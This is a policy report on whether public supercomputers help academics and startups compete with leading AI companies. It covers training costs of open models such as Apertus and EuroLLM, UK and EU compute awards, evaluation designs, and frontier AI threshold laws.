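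If OpenAI had devoted a tenth of its December 2025 compute to one final training run (a hypothetical share), that run would have had about 174,000 H100-equivalents, or 32 times Isambard-AI and about seven times JUPITER. These ratios are much smaller than 271 and 58, but no public program could match even this run without new machines. Companies may also commit more compute to single runs in future. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that, on current trends, the largest run in two years could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than any site has today.

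A team that tries to train a large model on Isambard-AI will also need to test designs, data and settings before the final run, and it will have to take that time from the same award. The 54 days in the table are therefore the minimum for a 10^25 model. To compete for customers, the team will also need chips to serve them, which few public awards are designed to provide.

More compute also doesn't always produce a better model. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers have found other ways to spend compute, including further training on problems with checkable answers and letting a model work longer on each question. Rankings of models by training FLOP therefore call for caution, but the change helps public programs little because these methods also use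 a great deal of compute.

Better methods do help a team that is content to follow. To check its method of estimating compute from test scores, Epoch AI applied it to models whose training compute was already known. DeepSeek-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP but had used only 1.0 × 10^24. Part of the difference is probably error in the estimation method, which underestimated the compute behind Meta's largest Llama 3 model by about a third. Still, Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also scored as if it had used about twice its real compute.

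A training run the size of DeepSeek-V2's would take about 700,000 GPU-hours. That is less than six days on all of Isambard-AI, but nearly five times the largest Innovator award.

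## What academics have done with public compute

Academics have trained complete language models on public supercomputers, the largest with 176 billion parameters. On one standard test, two of the best recent models scored about as well as OpenAI's models from three years earlier. Public machines have therefore let academics build models that lag behind the frontier, but not compete at it. Academics have also used these machines for research that companies have little reason to do, such as training dozens of small models to compare languages.

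### How much compute academics have

In the early 2010s, academic labs built about 65% of the large AI models of the day. By the early 2020s their share had fallen to about 10%, as Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found. They studied 650 models notable for their citations, historical importance or record results, and counted a model as large if it ranked in the top quarter of its contemporaries by training compute. Industry-only teams produced about 81% of the large models in 2022. For 2024, Epoch AI identified no notable models at all from academia, according to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

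Hardware explains part of this. In 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, teams with industry authors reported using machines about five times as powerful as other teams' machines. More GPU-hours would do little about two other causes that Besiroglu and colleagues point to: a shortage of engineers who can run large clusters, and the wider range of questions that academics study, many of which need few chips.

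*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers, mostly PhD students, at 35 institutions and found that a typical academic could use about four GPUs for days at a time in 2024. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% could not run a job across several servers. The sample is small and was recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so researchers unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to answer.

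Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware would take to train several models. They timed a few training steps for each model, searched for the fastest settings, and extrapolated to a full run. Pythia-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With better settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days, using 72 GPU-days instead of 192. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four GPUs 170 days. A lab with four GPUs can therefore run training experiments, but only on small models.

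Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found a median of four GPUs. They examined 5,889 papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, including some by company researchers. Only about one in six disclosed how many GPUs it used. The team also compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments left out of the paper. The true median may therefore be higher.

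Many researchers don't regard compute as their main problem. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 US AI researchers, about two-thirds of them academics. Ninety percent rated talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budgets doubled, about half said they would first hire people and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. In its report on the same survey, CSET found that most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry. This is evidence against the NAIRR Task Force's hope that public compute would keep researchers in universities.

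Most of the survey's answers date from June 2022, before ChatGPT, so it is a weak guide to the present. It may also understate the shortage of compute, because researchers who had already given up on large models would have had few recent projects that failed for lack of chips. The heaviest users of compute did worry about getting enough, so extra GPU-hours would probably help a minority of academics a great deal.

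Academics can also do influential work on modest hardware. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail about their hardware, the 20% with the most powerful GPUs had 84–90% of the total processing speed but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking.

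These are correlations, and they measure the size of a machine rather than how long a team used it. Citations are also a poor guide to concentration. If an academic invents a better training method on four GPUs, Google can apply it to a hundred thousand, so influential academic research may strengthen the leading companies.

### Large models trained on public machines

Four projects show what academics can do with far more than four GPUs. The table also includes Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, trained on a private cluster.

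| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training FLOP | GPUs used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | about 4 × 10^23 | 384 A100s, almost all that the machine had |
| Apertus (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2,048 to 4,096 of 10,752 GH200s (19–38%) |
| EuroLLM-22B (2026) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 22.6 billion | about 5.4 × 10^23 | 400 of 4,480 H100s (9%) |
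| Prelude 9B (2026) | Leonardo, Italy | 9.1 billion | about 5.5 × 10^23 | 1,024 of 13,824 A100s (7%) |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Private cluster, Texas | 32 billion | about 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,024 H100s, all dedicated to Olmo |

The Apertus team published its own FLOP estimate. BLOOM's figure is calculated from its GPU-hours, and the others are based on the standard rule that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token.

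An open collaboration called BigScience set the precedent for training large models on public compute. It trained BLOOM over about three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training took 1.08 million GPU-hours. The model was almost exactly the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. But Google's PaLM, also from 2022, took about six times as much compute as BLOOM, and GPT-4 took about 50 times as much.

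Apertus is the largest of the four public projects by compute. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing center. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 million GPU-hours, or 40 times the largest award on Britain's Innovator route. GPT-4 had used about three times as much compute as Apertus, and Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, had used about 74 times as much.

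Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. In March 2023, OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. This puts Apertus about three years behind OpenAI, though the comparison is rough because the test conditions differed. In the Swiss team's own tests, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 87.5%. It has the same number of parameters as Apertus, and anyone can download it.

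Some of this gap reflects the team's choices. The developers left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and drew about 40% of the training text from languages other than English. They had also not yet used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, as most rival developers had. In return, Apertus beat every other fully open model in the comparison on a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages. (A fully open model comes with its training data and code, so other researchers can check or repeat the work.)

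The project needed engineers as well as chips. Early runs on 2,048 GPUs slowed unpredictably until staff moved the data to faster storage and worked around a fault in an Nvidia driver. They also patched the operating system and kept spare servers ready. A university team with the same GPU-hours but without such engineers would have got much less out of them.

### Models from the EU's machines

The EU's supercomputers have supported several smaller models. A group of universities and companies built EuroLLM-22B to cover all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. They trained it on 400 H100s, according to the project's announcement, *EuroLLM 22B*. The technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), compares the model with Apertus, Olmo and models from Google and Alibaba on the same tests:

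| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Translation, EU languages (WMT24++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.9 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 76.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 69.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 83.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80.1 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 80.4 | 88.5 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | 84.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 81.8 |

EuroLLM-22B matches the best of these models in translation, the task closest to its public mission, but trails well behind the companies' models in everything else. Its developers chose the tests and used other AI models to grade the answers, so small differences mean little. Google and Alibaba give away the models compared here and have stronger ones, so the gap to the frontier is larger than the table shows.

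EuroLLM's developers also relied on companies for some of their training data, using text from Alibaba's, Google's and Meta's models to teach EuroLLM to solve problems and follow instructions. This is a cheap way to follow the leading companies, but it works only as long as companies keep releasing good models and let others train on the output.

The newest EU-funded model is Prelude 9B, which the OpenEuroLLM consortium released on December 3, 2026, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026). The release was a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant, and a chat version was due within weeks. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the model's design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3 and that it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Grok 4, released 17 months earlier, used about 900 times as much compute.

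OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced an award of more than 10 million GPU-hours, well above what Apertus used. But the award covers four supercomputers in four countries, which the consortium can't link into one training cluster, and some of their chips are much slower than the ones Apertus used. Three months later, OpenEuroLLM (2026) said it would need still more compute.

EuroLLM's next award is 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. That equals a little over three days on the whole machine. Companies can also win awards of this size. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology firm, won 2 million GPU-hours on Finland's LUMI in a European Commission competition and built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, described in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

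### What a dedicated cluster adds

The Allen Institute's Olmo models suggest that academics need more than a large allocation. The institute trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Training took less than a quarter of the GPU-hours used for Apertus. Yet Olmo 3.1, an updated version with more reinforcement learning, scored about twice as high as Apertus in mathematics and coding, though it was the weakest of the five models in translation.

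If it ran nothing else, Isambard-AI could supply the GPU-hours for Olmo 3's 56 days of training in under two weeks. It would take about 16 days to supply the 2.1 million GPU-hours that *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025. A public machine could therefore supply enough compute to train a respectable open model, counting only the final training run.

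The final run is a small part of the work, though. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) calculated in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that developing the whole Olmo 3 family took 8.34 million GPU-hours. Experiments, tests of different data and settings, and failed runs used 82% of that, while the final runs used only 1.49 million GPU-hours. A program that sized its award to the final runs would cover less than a fifth of the compute the team needed.

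Experiments also need steady access, because each result determines what the team tries next. The Allen Institute could use its 1,024 GPUs every day, while a university team with a six-month award may have to wait in a queue between experiments and then reapply. Comparing Olmo with Apertus doesn't fully test this explanation, because the Olmo team had also built earlier versions and concentrated on English.

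Olmo has also had public help. The institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge, to generate training data. Morrison and colleagues count each half of Frontier's double chips as a GPU, so each GPU-hour provides much less compute than an hour on an H100. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years, $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia, for a project led by the institute to build open models for science.

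NSF's share averages $15 million a year, half of what Congress gave the entire NAIRR pilot for fiscal 2026. Giving that much to one team makes a strong open model more likely, and other academics can then study or adapt it. But it also leaves the best fully open alternative to the companies' models dependent on Nvidia, which provides half of the project's support.

### Research that needs no frontier training

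Much academic research depends on controlling how a model learns, which a researcher can do with a small model. In July 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) and a related project released 38 models with 2.15 billion parameters each, each for a different language. The projects gave every model the same design and amount of text and saved copies throughout training, so other researchers can see how learning differs between languages. Each model took about 3,000 GPU-hours on LUMI, and the whole set took about 114,000. That is less than one of Britain's largest Innovator awards, though LUMI's chips are slower. A company would have little reason to build 38 nearly identical models that few customers would want.

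Public machines can also produce shared data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) used LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 to create a trillion-token collection of training text translated across 36 languages. The collection fits the public-goods argument for free compute unusually well because any number of teams can use it.

Controlled training experiments can correct mistakes about why a model works. Researchers attributed the success of CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model that connects images with text, to its training method, but later experiments showed that they had given the method too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field could catch such errors sooner if more small groups could train models.

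The Swiss team's work on memorisation is another example. A language model can sometimes recite passages from its training text, which creates problems for privacy and copyright. The team trained Apertus with a method that skips some tokens when measuring the model's errors, to keep it from learning whole passages word for word. In tests on passages the model had seen up to 128 times, the method strongly suppressed recitation. Outsiders can test a commercial model for recitation, but they can't run this experiment on it because they don't control how often it sees a passage in training.

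Scientific models can be small too. Besiroglu and colleagues report that an academic-led team used Oak Ridge's supercomputers to train ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences, with less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model. Walrus, which the research group Polymathic AI released in 2025, predicts how fluids, plasmas and similar systems move. It has 1.3 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Apertus.

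NAIRR's first 35 awards, which NSF announced in May 2024, included many projects of this kind. One team planned to map permafrost damage by applying AI to satellite images. Another planned a general model for the aquatic sciences that other researchers could adapt to their own problems.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

Academics probably could not have trained their largest models without public compute. The final run for Apertus used 6 million GPU-hours, which would have cost about $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour and taken a lab with four GPUs about 170 years. But other Swiss researchers could have used those GPU-hours, so the gain from Apertus is the value of the model minus the value of the projects it displaced.

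It is much less clear whether small awards made projects possible that would not have happened otherwise. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users on NSF's shared national machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These researchers are the most likely to have a university cluster or a grant they could use instead. A public award may have let them start sooner or run more experiments, but many would have done some version of the project without it.

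Project counts can't settle this because they show only how many awards a program made. Success stories are only slightly better evidence, since reviewers try to choose teams that would do well anywhere. Studies that link compute to citations have the same problem. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more cited papers, but those institutions also tend to have more money and better-known researchers.

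As with startups, a better test would compare teams that narrowly won an award with teams that narrowly missed one. Their proposals should be about equally good on average, so later differences would mostly reflect the award. An evaluator could follow both groups for three years and record the papers and models they produced, whether anyone else used them, and how much compute each team obtained from any source. If the rejected teams found GPUs elsewhere and finished the same work six months later, the program would only have sped up the work by six months.

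The method needs reviewers' scores and a clear cutoff. NAIRR sometimes gives successful applicants less than they requested, so an evaluator would also have to account for the size of each award. EuroHPC awards compute for AI research first come, first served after peer review, so the fairest comparison there would be between approved teams that applied just before the machine filled up and those that applied just after.

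To measure the effect on concentration, the evaluator would also have to find out who used the finished models and what they would have used otherwise. If a Latvian ministry chose a public model over OpenAI's, OpenAI would lose a customer. A linguist's download of the same model for an experiment that no commercial model allows would be evidence of useful research, but it wouldn't affect OpenAI's sales.

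## Whether startups can use public compute to compete

No startup is known to have begun on public compute and reached the frontier. The closest case is the French company Mistral, which used an EU supercomputer in its first year but also rented private chips, and has since borrowed $830 million to buy its own. Startups that build applied products, such as software for reading medical scans, need far less compute and have a better chance of getting enough from a public program. Their main difficulty comes once they have a working model and need machines that can serve paying customers.

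### Mistral's move to its own chips

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, a few months after the company started. *Europe's AI U-turn raises doubts, hopes* (Struta, 2025) reports that Mistral built the model on Leonardo, an EU supercomputer in Italy. The model's paper supports only part of this. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) thank Leonardo's operators for "their resources and help", but also thank CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, for round-the-clock help with Mistral's cluster. CoreWeave attributes the model's quick release partly to its H100 chips, though it has a commercial reason to claim the credit. The paper doesn't give the GPU-hours used on each system, so Mistral may have used Leonardo for most of the training or only for some early experiments.

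Mistral 7B, a small model with seven billion parameters, beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every test that Jiang and colleagues reported. But it scored 60.1% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%.

Mistral would probably have built the model without Leonardo, perhaps a little later or at greater cost. It signed its first contract for H100s in 2023 and added clusters of newer chips over the next two years, according to CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*. A company that can rent H100s within months of starting doesn't depend on public compute to exist. But Mistral is only one company, and other developers' early training runs might include a clearer success.

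Mistral AI called GPUs "expensive and scarce" in *Mistral Compute* (2025) and announced that it would build infrastructure for itself and its customers. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a data center south of Paris (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). If each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, as at Colossus 2, the purchase comes to 34,500 H100-equivalents. That is more than six times the size of Isambard-AI and could supply a million H100-hours in about 29 hours, but Colossus 2 is about 43 times as large.

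The French state helped pay for this expansion through its public investment bank, Bpifrance, which was one of the seven lenders. The state was also a customer. According to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mistral began selling computing capacity in August 2026 before building it, and one of its five main customers was Caisse des Dépôts, a state financial institution. The customers commit for around five years and can't leave early, which gives Mistral predictable income to borrow against. Another of the five, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, had led an investment round in Mistral the year before, so its order is weaker evidence of market demand.

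A state loan or a long-term order can be more useful to a company of Mistral's size than time on a research machine. Either also lets Mistral use the chips commercially, which a free research award usually doesn't.

Investors have since put another €3 billion into Mistral, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026). That makes it a serious competitor in Europe, but it still depends partly on the largest companies. Microsoft has agreed to use some of Mistral's European GPU capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), and Nvidia supplies the chips. Mistral aims for up to one gigawatt of computing across Europe by 2030, which is less than the hardware at Colossus 2 can already draw.

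### Britain's awards to startups

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit is trying to help companies before they can borrow hundreds of millions. In April 2026 it gave six startups access to up to one million GPU-hours each on public supercomputers, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

Three of the six are developing models or agents with fairly broad uses. Cosine makes coding models for defense and regulated industries, Cursive is working on agents that keep learning as they are used, and Odyssey builds "world models", which learn to predict how a scene will change. The other three have narrower aims. Prima Mente models the biology of brain diseases, Twig Bio designs microbes for manufacturing, and Doubleword makes software that helps businesses run AI models cheaply on their own systems.

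Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, as Tarre reported in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026). At 40% utilisation, that provides about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Even the maximum award of one million GPU-hours is less than the 1.4 million used for Olmo 3's final training run. No company could train a frontier general-purpose model from scratch on this amount with known methods. A startup could use it to train a specialised model, adapt an open one, or test a new design at a small scale.

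Sovereign AI appears to accept this limit, since it says it wants new kinds of model that "don't require hyperscaler budgets." If Cursive, for example, found a way to train agents with much less compute, its award could matter far more than the FLOP total suggests. But it would then have to stay ahead of larger companies that could apply the same idea with more chips.

Demand for the awards far exceeds supply. Startups requested 67 million GPU-hours in three months. If each of the first six winners received the maximum, their awards would total six million GPU-hours, or 9% of that amount. In June, Sovereign AI doubled the compute available to the startups it supports. The initial round has since closed, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.

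The estimated share of the national resource that goes to startups depends on the assumed price of a GPU-hour. In March, Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* put the value of startups' access at around £20 million a year, or about $27 million. That buys about 5 million GPU-hours at the cloud price of $5.60 used earlier, or nearly 14 million at $2. The original share was therefore between a tenth and just over a quarter of the roughly 48 million GPU-hours that all of Isambard-AI could supply in a year. After doubling, a year's allocation would cover roughly 15% to 40% of the hours that startups requested in the first three months.

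A separate open call on the same machine offers 8 million GPU-hours in total, and applicants can request up to 1.4 million each, according to the UK government. That is well above the limit for Sovereign AI's startups, but it comes with usage quotas. Spread evenly over six months, 1.4 million GPU-hours would keep about 320 GPUs running. A team that wanted 2,500 GPUs for three weeks would stay within the 1.4 million limit, but the quotas might prevent it from using its hours that quickly.

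In return for compute, the government has obtained a right of first refusal on future investment in several of the companies. This gives taxpayers a chance to share in the gains if a company succeeds. It doesn't obviously protect competition, because a right to invest in Cosine doesn't include a right to stop Google from buying it.

The awards are less than eight months old, so there is little evidence to judge them by. Doubleword has won one of the first two contracts under a £180 million government scheme that lets companies keep their intellectual property, as Wraight reported in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026). The contract brings Doubleword revenue and a customer it can mention to other buyers, but that customer is the same government that gave it free compute. Sales to businesses that had considered a hyperscaler's service would be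 stronger evidence that Doubleword can compete.

### What applied startups want

Applied startups can benefit from much smaller awards. The UK government cites Astronomical AI, a small company that has used the AI Research Resource to develop tools for diagnosing lung cancer and planning radiotherapy.

The most detailed evidence on these companies comes from Interface's ten interviews in Poland. Five were with startups, three in healthcare and life sciences, one in space technology and one in defense. Four were with industry associations and research bodies, and one was with Cyfronet, which will run the GAIA AI factory in Kraków. Interface asked about needs on the one side and plans on the other, so many of the startups' concerns can be set beside Cyfronet's replies:

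| Concern | Raised by (of 10) | Cyfronet's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data in Europe | 10 | Data stays in the European Economic Area by default |
| Cost of compute | 7, including all five startups | Free for startups, but only half of the machine is covered so far |
| Protecting intellectual property | 6 | Users keep full ownership |
| Lack of usable data | 6 | Prepared satellite images now, and a data lab shared with other AI factories later |
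| Bureaucracy | 5 | Customers who need the fastest access can use commercial clouds |
| Support from local staff | 5 | Engineers in Kraków are available by phone and in person |
| Easy moves between providers | 4 | Successful companies are expected to move on |
| Isolation that would pass an outside audit | 3 | Each user has separate computing and storage, backed by security certificates |

The ten respondents usually mentioned European storage as a reason for companies in regulated fields, such as defense and health, to choose a public machine. Not all ten needed it themselves.

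A low price alone won't persuade every startup to use public compute. One startup tried data center services and then bought its own machines, mainly to save money but also to protect its data, which it considered the source of up to 95% of the company's value. Free GPU-hours might let this company run larger experiments, or they might only replace hardware it would have bought anyway, saving it money without leading to any new work.

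Interface concludes from the interviews that most of these companies would probably be satisfied with Amazon or Microsoft if the contract guaranteed European storage, ownership of their work, no commercial use of their data, and independent audits. They care more about these terms than about whether the provider is European. A public machine that meets the terms may attract them for a while, but a hyperscaler could win them back by offering the same ones.

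Cyfronet doesn't regard this as a failure. Marek Kasztelnik, who coordinates GAIA, calls the AI factory an incubator and compares it with venture capital. Polish startups struggle to find investors, and those that do must usually give up part of the company. GAIA would let them build a product without giving up shares. Once a startup has customers, it would move to a commercial cloud or its own hardware and free the machine for the next company.

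Under this plan, public compute could increase competition among makers of medical or satellite software while bringing new customers to the cloud companies. A program could therefore reduce concentration in the software market without changing it in the cloud market.

Neither Polish AI factory was running at the time, so all of this describes what people expected. None of the startups could report how long approval took at GAIA or whether its engineers solved their problems. The sample is also very small and concentrated in fields where strict data rules make a public machine unusually attractive. A startup that makes advertising software might answer very differently. Interface expects the practical requirements to apply in other countries too, but it has no evidence on whether demand for free access would exceed supply.

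### Delays and subsidy rules

One Polish founder wanted a decision within two to four weeks, with access to the machine soon afterward. Britain's route for small companies is slower. UKRI (2025) aims to review Rapid Access applications monthly and to provide access within two months. Under the Innovator route, a team that hasn't already used a smaller award must spend its first month proving that its plan works before UKRI releases the full award.

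These checks are meant to catch badly prepared jobs, which can waste thousands of GPU-hours. But if access took the full two months, a startup with six months of cash left would spend a third of that time waiting. Public bodies can move faster. University of Bristol engineers were already onboarding the first Sovereign AI companies when the government announced the awards, according to the university's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Britain's cloud trial accepted applications for one week in July and planned to bring in the winners in August.

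Delays caused by subsidy law are harder to shorten. The EU restricts state aid, which is government help that favors selected companies and could distort competition. According to Kasztelnik, an exemption covers the half of each AI factory that EuroHPC funds, so GAIA can offer that half free to startups. The other half belongs to Poland, which has not settled its rules for giving it away. Until it does, GAIA can provide the promised free access on only the EuroHPC half. Interface suspects that other countries have the same problem, though it studied only Poland. It suggests an EU-wide template for the national half.

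British rules limit how much of a project's cost the free compute can cover. For a small company, UKRI sets the maximum at 70% for early research and 45% for product development. A medium-sized company developing a product is limited to 35%. If a small company uses the full 20,000 GPU-hours of a Rapid Access award to develop a product, the compute is worth $40,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The project must then cost at least $89,000, of which the company pays $49,000. At $5.60 per GPU-hour, the company's share rises to about $137,000.

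Because software development counts toward the project's cost, a company that already pays several engineers may meet this requirement easily, while two founders working without salaries may not. The rule therefore favors startups that have already raised some money, although advocates of free compute usually argue that it helps startups investors have overlooked.

### From a trained model to paying customers

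The AI factories are free for startups that use them for "innovation purposes", while commercial users pay per use, a European Commission spokesperson told Struta. In Britain, Rapid Access covers only work done before a product reaches the market. Both rules help governments avoid subsidising ordinary business, but they also end free access at about the time a startup starts getting customers.

Running a finished model can be the most expensive stage. One Polish founder pointed out that training lasts a month or two, while the finished model has to run day and night for a year or more. A service that needs 64 GPUs around the clock uses about 560,000 GPU-hours a year, more than Cosine's entire award. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1.1 million.

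The startups disagreed about whether governments should help them run finished products. One founder thought that Polish AI factories should concentrate on training and leave the rest to commercial clouds, which have data centers near customers around the world. Four of the five startups named training as their main reason to use a public machine. Cyfronet is willing to support both training and finished products, and it already runs open models for some clients who build their own applications on top of them. But every GPU that runs a finished product is unavailable for training, so a factory that kept hosting its successful companies would have less room for new ones.

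Paying customers also expect guarantees. Mistral AI offers businesses a committed level of service and a choice of where it processes their data. One of the Polish startups was worried that public machines came with no service agreement, and Interface recommends that AI factories publish minimum standards for response times and security before they open to companies. Without them, a startup could lose a customer because of an outage, and the operator would owe the startup nothing.

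Moving between machines can take a lot of work too. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a British AI video company that builds its products on Amazon's and Google's clouds, told Struta that supercomputers run specific software that makes it harder to move work than on a commercial cloud. Even within the EU's network, Finland's LUMI uses AMD's software for AI chips and Spain's MareNostrum 5 uses Nvidia's. EuroHPC opened a common access point for its supercomputers in April 2026 and plans to add the AI factories later, but this won't make the machines' software compatible.

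Some of these problems are much easier to fix than a shortage of chips. An AI factory could copy the interfaces that commercial clouds use, as one founder suggested, and a government could offer startups credits for their first year of serving customers. Startups would probably spend those credits with a hyperscaler, though, unless the program required a smaller provider.

### How many companies use the AI factories

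EuroHPC doesn't appear to have published how many companies use the AI factories, how many GPU-hours they receive, or how many return as paying customers. Its total of 2,334 projects since 2021 also includes university projects and science other than AI.

EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026), held in November, introduced the access routes and funding available to small companies. The success stories on its program were in life sciences and atmospheric physics, the latter from an Oxford researcher. One webinar is a poor sample, but companies that had built successful products on the AI factories would have been obvious choices as speakers.

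Individual awards show that the EU can support large projects. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* describes a model focused on Italian and other European languages that received 300,000 node-hours on Leonardo for two months. At four GPUs per node, that is about 1.2 million GPU-hours, more than Sovereign AI's limit, though Leonardo's older chips do much less work per hour. Tilde, a company, received an even larger award of 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI. Two large awards are little evidence of how the typical small firm fares, and the EU could provide better evidence by publishing figures on applications, awards and hours used for each type of organization.

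### What would show that the compute made a difference

Founders' statements are weak evidence that public compute helps startups compete. In the government's announcement, Cosine's co-founder Yang Li said the award meant its model would train on British public infrastructure for the first time. By then, Cosine had spent two years offering its technology to defense companies, so the award may have changed where it trained the model more than whether it could build one. Twig Bio had already built the dataset for its model and said the award would let it train at a larger scale. This is a better example of public compute making new work possible, provided investors wouldn't have paid for the same training.

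Selection rules can screen out some of the projects that would have gone ahead without public compute. In an earlier call for researchers to use Isambard-AI, the UK government asked for evidence that a shortage of compute, not expertise, was limiting their progress. A startup could answer a similar question with invoices from cloud companies, a list of experiments it had postponed, and a price for the compute it needed. But applicants can tailor their evidence to what reviewers are looking for, and even an honest founder may not know whether an investor would soon have paid for the compute.

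Britain's cloud trial offers a way around this. The *Cloud access call* listed additionality as a scoring criterion and allowed for a ballot if too many companies applied. In that case, officials would remove weak applications and choose about 20 winners at random from the rest. Winners and losers would both take part in surveys and interviews. A ballot is better than the method suggested earlier, which compares companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, because only chance would separate the two groups.

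The experiment would still be small. In a hypothetical round, half of 20 winners might raise new investment within two years, compared with 30% of 60 losing applicants. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the credits had no effect. The government could solve this problem by using the same design for several rounds and combining the results. However, it also planned to put losing applicants on a reserve list, and any who received credits in a later round would no longer show how applicants fare without them.

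Investment is also only a partial measure of whether startups can compete. Evaluators should record how much compute the losing applicants bought, whether winning or losing applicants took customers from the leading AI companies, and which cloud provider the winners used after their credits ran out.

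## Whether public compute relieves the burdens that governance creates

Almost nobody who wins time on a public machine trains a model large enough to fall under the main laws on frontier AI. Free compute benefits these users, but it doesn't offset a regulatory burden because they have none. A developer that crossed one of the legal thresholds would need lawyers, security staff and safety testers, and it couldn't pay them with GPU-hours. A public facility could provide some of that help itself. A cap on the most capable models might do more to narrow the gap between large and small developers, depending on what the cap measures.

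### Who the threshold laws cover

The EU's AI Act has the lowest frontier threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models above it must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

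| Law | Threshold | Companies with the heaviest duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All above the threshold | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

Illinois has a law that starts in 2027 too, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

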